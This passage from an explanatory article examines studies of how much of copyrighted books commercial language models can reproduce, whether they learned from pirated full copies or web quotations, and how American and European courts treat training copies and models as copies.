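Liu and colleagues also searched two corpora derived from Common Crawl, with more than 8 trillion tokens between them, for the passages that models had recited from 81 copyrighted books. About 61 percent of the passages, and 90 percent of those longer than 150 words, were in neither corpus. Yet 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, a large pirate library. The researchers call this strong circumstantial evidence that the models learned from complete books rather than excerpts on the web.

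These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the search counted only exact matches. Such searches miss most long passages even when the book is in the corpus, as Nik Khah's did. We would therefore expect the jump from 61 to 90 percent even if the web had many slightly altered copies. A search that allowed small edits would be a fairer test.

The 80 books found in pirate libraries should also be compared with books that the models barely know. If those books are just as likely to be in the libraries, finding the 80 there is little evidence of why the models can recite them. It does show that a developer could have obtained complete copies.

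The three models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, also tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. That data could be the same pirated files, but it could equally be the same popular quotations, since every developer crawls Goodreads.

### Near-complete books from commercial models

The longest recitations are hard to explain by quotations. *Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, reports how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* four commercial models produced in a single run each. The measure counts only long blocks of nearly exact text:

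| Model | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94 percent of three other books, one of them in copyright. These results are not typical. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, and most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. They warn against using the figures to rank the models, since the settings differed. GPT-4.1's 4.0 percent is a poor guide to what it had learned, because the model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter.

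A model that writes 95.8 percent of a novel nearly verbatim has almost certainly trained on the complete text. OpenAI's comparison with the Gettysburg Address, which a model might learn from hundreds of sources, can explain how a model reproduces a famous paragraph, but people do not quote every page of a 300-page novel. The comparison still partly applies if the sources were complete copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain and available in full on many websites. A developer could have collected dozens of whole copies of such books without downloading a book collection.

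### What the source changes in copyright law

Copyright law distinguishes between the copies a developer makes to train a model and any copy inside the finished model. The source of a passage matters mostly for the training copies.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* reports that developers in the American cases about training concede that they copied the works and argue that this was fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. If both sides agree that a book was in the corpus, a chapter recited by the model adds little evidence that the developer copied it. Two federal district courts accepted the defense in 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, although the *Kadrey* court stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Another court rejected the defense for Ross Intelligence, which had copied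 Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool.

The source matters more when a developer does not admit to having the whole book. A model that reproduces long passages not quoted elsewhere suggests that the developer had a full copy, while one that reproduces only famous lines does not. Training on quotations may also be unlawful, since copying a small part of a work can infringe if that part contains more than a trivial amount of the author's own expression.

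The law is less settled on whether the model itself is a copy. Mark Lemley, a law professor who has represented AI companies in several of these cases, and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper argue in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that American courts will probably apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B would meet this test because a short prompt and a fixed procedure produce the book every time, but *Sandman Slim* would not. If extracting a book takes thousands of attempts, they think the model probably holds ingredients for a copy but not the copy itself.

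This test does not depend on how the model learned the text. A model that could easily recite a novel would contain a copy even if it had learned the novel entirely from quotations, while a model trained on the complete file might not contain one. By this standard, the 12 to 19 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama can produce within 100,000 attempts is more relevant than the 68.5 percent it has memorized, and even that smaller share may be too hard to extract. Who wrote the words still matters, because a novelist has no claim to a line of Poe's or a standard copyright notice. The authors would prefer a rule based only on a model's outputs, but they doubt that current law allows it.

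Developers deny that their models contain copies. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI telling the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from" and consist of numbers, and Google said much the same. The Copyright Office has since taken the view that anything contained in a model's parameters is a fixed copy. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that their results are compelling evidence of stored copies and undermine fair-use rulings that relied on developers' safeguards. Cooper published the critique of their measurements after people considering lawsuits asked about citing the paper, and says the critique takes no side on fair use.

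A rightsholder has more to gain from proving that the model itself is a copy of a book than from proving that a single output infringes. Every download of an openly released model would then make another copy of the book, and a court could order the model destroyed, although fair use might still protect the developer. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT's underlying model contained copies of song lyrics; the ruling is under appeal. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, on different evidence. When the article was published in 2026, no American court had decided the question.
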